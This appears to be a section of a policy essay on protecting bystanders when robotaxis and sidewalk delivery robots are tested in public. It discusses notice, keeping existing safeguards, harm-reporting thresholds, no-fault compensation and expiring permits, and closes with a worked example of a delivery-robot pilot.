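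Drivers may already be treating Waymo's cars differently. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used Waymo's recordings to compare 706 cut-ins in front of its cars with 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of a human driver. The drivers may have been exploiting the cars' caution, or correctly judging that the cars would brake smoothly.

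The finding is less alarming than it sounds. In nine out of ten cut-ins in front of a Waymo, the gap was not closing, and gaps under five metres were rarer than with human drivers. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise by their bulky sensors, so leaving off a cyan lamp would do little to prevent exploitation.

Even perfect notice provides only the "informed" part of informed consent. A lamp is also poor notice, because it gives pedestrians no information about crash rates, footage or whom to call, and blind pedestrians cannot see it. Some rules for sidewalk robots are slightly better. Virginia, for example, requires each robot to display an identification number and the operator's name and contact details, which at least lets people complain.

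### Keeping the protection people already have

If bystanders cannot insist on safety by refusing a machine, someone else has to insist on it for them. Millar and Heppner propose a *standard-of-care* rule, under which companies testing in public must leave existing safeguards in place. They take the rule from medicine, where researchers normally cannot withhold the best proven treatment to test a new one. In Tempe, the equivalent of that treatment was Volvo's automatic braking, which Uber had switched off.

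A ban on removing any safeguard would be too strict. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to stop requiring hand and foot brake controls in vehicles that only software can drive (Vimal, 2026, *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles*). By October, according to Potter, it had decided to drop the brake-pedal requirement. A brake pedal protects pedestrians only if somebody is there to press it. Removing it from a car that never has a driver adds little risk for them, but removing it from a test car with a safety driver would take away the last defence against a software error.

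Under the medical rule, researchers may replace an established treatment if the evidence suggests that the new one is at least as good. By the same reasoning, a company could replace a safeguard after showing that bystanders would be no worse protected.

American law has a similar test. A manufacturer can seek an exemption from a federal safety standard by showing that its vehicle has "an overall safety level at least equal" to that of vehicles without an exemption. NHTSA must publish the application and invite comments, according to a notice in the Federal Register. But "overall" could let better protection for passengers offset worse protection for pedestrians. The British public seems unlikely to accept that trade. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023), which drew on a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops about a self-driving bus, found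 broad support for protecting all road users equally and for never taking risks to save time or money.

Under a standard-of-care rule, a bystander meets a safer machine than she otherwise might, but a regulator or an engineer decides what is safe enough. She might have set a higher standard, as most people in the British and American surveys did.

### Reporting harm and deciding when to stop

Safeguards can fail, so Millar and Heppner also want companies to report harm the way drug makers do. They suggest that the industry could agree on thresholds in advance and halt a test that exceeds them.

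The United States already requires developers to notify NHTSA of crashes and injuries involving their vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive. The agency can then investigate and order a recall, but no set number of injuries automatically stops a fleet. Officials have to decide whether to stop one after people have been hurt and while the company argues against it.

Suppose that a city instead announced beforehand that it would suspend any new fleet that had four or more injury crashes in its first million miles. Human drivers would have about 3.8 over that distance, and Waymo's cars about 0.7. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the rule would work like this:

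| How dangerous the new fleet is | Chance of suspension |
|---|---:|
| As safe as Waymo's | 0.5% |
| The same as human drivers | 52% |
| Twice as dangerous as human drivers | 94% |

The rule would stop most very dangerous fleets and hardly ever stop a very safe one. A fleet that matched human drivers would have about a 50% chance of being stopped. A small company might take years to drive a million miles, so the city would need a separate rule for deaths and serious injuries.

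Crash reports leave out much of what bothers bystanders. If a robotaxi frightens a cyclist without touching her, the incident may never appear in the federal data, whereas drug companies list side effects as minor as a dry mouth.

Goedicke and colleagues would go further and require test operators to share detailed data on near-crashes and on occasions when the automated system disengages. Their model is the FDA's public database of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, which competing manufacturers can read. If one company finds that its software handles a certain junction badly, other companies could learn this without endangering more people there.

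They also connect the data to consent. Approval by a public authority can stand in for each person's agreement only if the authority is properly informed, which it cannot be if only the company has the evidence. Sharing data can help a community make a better-informed decision, but it does not give anyone the power to make that decision.

### Who pays an injured bystander?

To recover the cost of her treatment and her lost wages, a pedestrian injured by a robotaxi in most of the United States has to show that somebody was at fault or that a product was defective. This can be simple when a human driver has run a red light. Against a robotaxi company, she may have to prove that the software was defective or that the company was careless in testing or supervising it. The company holds most of the evidence, and she would probably need an expert to interpret it.

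Companies often settle the most publicized cases. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, and Cruise reportedly paid at least $8 million to the woman its car had dragged. People with less serious injuries, such as a cyclist with a broken wrist, have far less bargaining power.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires insurers to compensate people injured when an insured vehicle causes an accident while lawfully driving itself. Victims do not have to prove fault or a defect, but they must show that the vehicle caused the accident, and they may receive less if they were careless themselves. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The scheme covers only vehicles that the government recognises as self-driving, so someone hit by a test car with a safety driver at the wheel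 would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

The manufacturer may end up paying under either system, but in Britain the insurer pays the pedestrian first and then has to argue with the manufacturer. Some American states have a limited version of this for all cars. In New York, a pedestrian hit by a car can normally claim up to $50,000 from the car's insurer for medical bills and lost earnings without proving fault.

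A robotaxi company could afford such a scheme if its cars were safe. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, paying an average of $100,000 for each, whoever was to blame, would cost about 7 cents a mile. The owner of a more dangerous fleet would pay more, and so would have a reason to make it safer.

Compensation can help to justify imposing a risk, as Nozick argued, but it is not permission. If a driver knocks down a garden wall and pays to rebuild it, the owner has no further claim for the cost, yet she never agreed to lose the wall. The injured pedestrian is in the same position, except that money may not restore her leg. She had no chance beforehand to name a price or to refuse altogether.

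Insurance also leaves out many of the harms bystanders complain about. It would not normally pay for a broken night's sleep, unwanted filming or a wheelchair user's detour across wet grass.

### Permission that runs out

A patient who changes her mind can leave a drug trial. A city or state can give its residents a substitute for that ability by issuing permits that start small, expire on a fixed date and give someone the power to suspend them. Residents can use this substitute only through officials or a vote.

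Some permits and exemptions already limit the number of vehicles or expire after a set time. Under the US federal exemption process, a manufacturer can sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year, according to Automotive Dive. An exemption based on equal overall safety lasts at most two years, after which the company must reapply. British permits for automated passenger services can last up to five years.

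If a permit has an expiry date, the company has to make its case again when it lapses, as supporters of Stockholm's congestion charge had to, and by then there is a local record to judge it on. With an open-ended permit, objectors must instead persuade officials to withdraw a service that riders and investors have come to depend on.

Short permits have drawbacks too. A company might not build a charging depot for a service that could end in a year, and a blind rider who has come to rely on the cars could lose her ride to work. It seems sensible to allow a few vehicles for a few months at first, then more vehicles for longer if the record is good.

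Waiting for a permit to expire is too slow in an emergency, so officials also need the power to suspend it within days. California used such a power on Waymo's freeway driving in November. Suspension works best if the permit says what will trigger it and what the company must show before restarting. Without those terms, the company cannot plan, and residents cannot tell whether officials are ignoring a problem.

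### A delivery-robot pilot on a busy sidewalk

To see how these safeguards work together, suppose a company wants to run ten delivery robots along half a mile of a busy shopping street. The robots make 100 trips a day at walking pace. About 60 people are on the sidewalk at any time, half going each way, and for simplicity they all walk the full half mile.

On each ten-minute trip, the robot passes 30 people who are already coming towards it when it sets off and another 30 who arrive along the way. At 100 trips a day, that makes 6,000 encounters a day, or 540,000 in a 90-day pilot. If one person in 100 uses a wheelchair, 60 encounters a day are with wheelchair users. If the robot blocks the way in only 1% of those, it will block a wheelchair user about four times a week.

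The city could attach these conditions to the permit:

| Safeguard | Condition |
|---|---|
| Notice | Each robot shows its number, its operator and a phone line that somebody answers. It makes a quiet sound for blind pedestrians, and signs on the street explain its cameras. |
| Existing protection | Robots leave at least four feet of sidewalk clear, never wait on a curb cut, and move away when someone asks. |
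| Reporting | Every week the company publishes its trips, collisions, blocked paths and complaints. |
| Stopping | The pilot stops if a robot injures anyone badly enough to need hospital treatment, or blocks wheelchair users three times in a week. |
| Redress | The company's insurer pays injured people first and argues about fault later. |
| Control | Three robots run for the first month and ten after that. The permit ends after 90 days unless the council votes to renew it. |

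The stopping rule matters most for wheelchair users. If all ten robots were running and each wheelchair user had a 1% chance of being blocked, the pilot would have about a 79% chance of being stopped within a week. If the company cut the chance of blocking to 0.1%, the chance of a stop in any given week would fall to about 1%. Publishing complaints is not enough by itself, because readers could easily overlook a few wheelchair users among half a million encounters.

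Insurance minimums also need to be set carefully. Virginia requires operators of delivery robots to have at least $100,000 of liability cover, but a claim from one elderly pedestrian with a broken hip could use up most of that.

Several people could still object, including a wheelchair user whose path a robot blocks. Her complaint is strong even if this happens only once, because she needs the curb cut to get off the road. Under the conditions, her complaint counts towards stopping the pilot, but she has to do the work of reporting it. She would have a further complaint if the city had designed the rules without consulting people with disabilities.

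Someone who dislikes the cameras would learn about them from the signs but could not refuse them. The city could meet most of her objection by also requiring the company to blur faces and delete footage quickly. She might still mind the company recording her on the way to the shops, even if it deleted the footage within a day.

Public notice, safety rules and accident insurance do not replace the income of a bicycle courier who loses deliveries to the robots. He would need either a share of the proceeds, such as retraining funded by a fee on each delivery, or a limit on the number of robots.

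Another resident may believe that a sidewalk is for people and that a company should not run its business there. She has read the signs, no robot has touched her, and she would receive compensation if one did. She can ask her council member to vote against renewal, but she may lose, and she cannot avoid the street without giving up its shops. The city cannot say that she agreed, but it can explain its reasons to her and tell her when it will reconsider.
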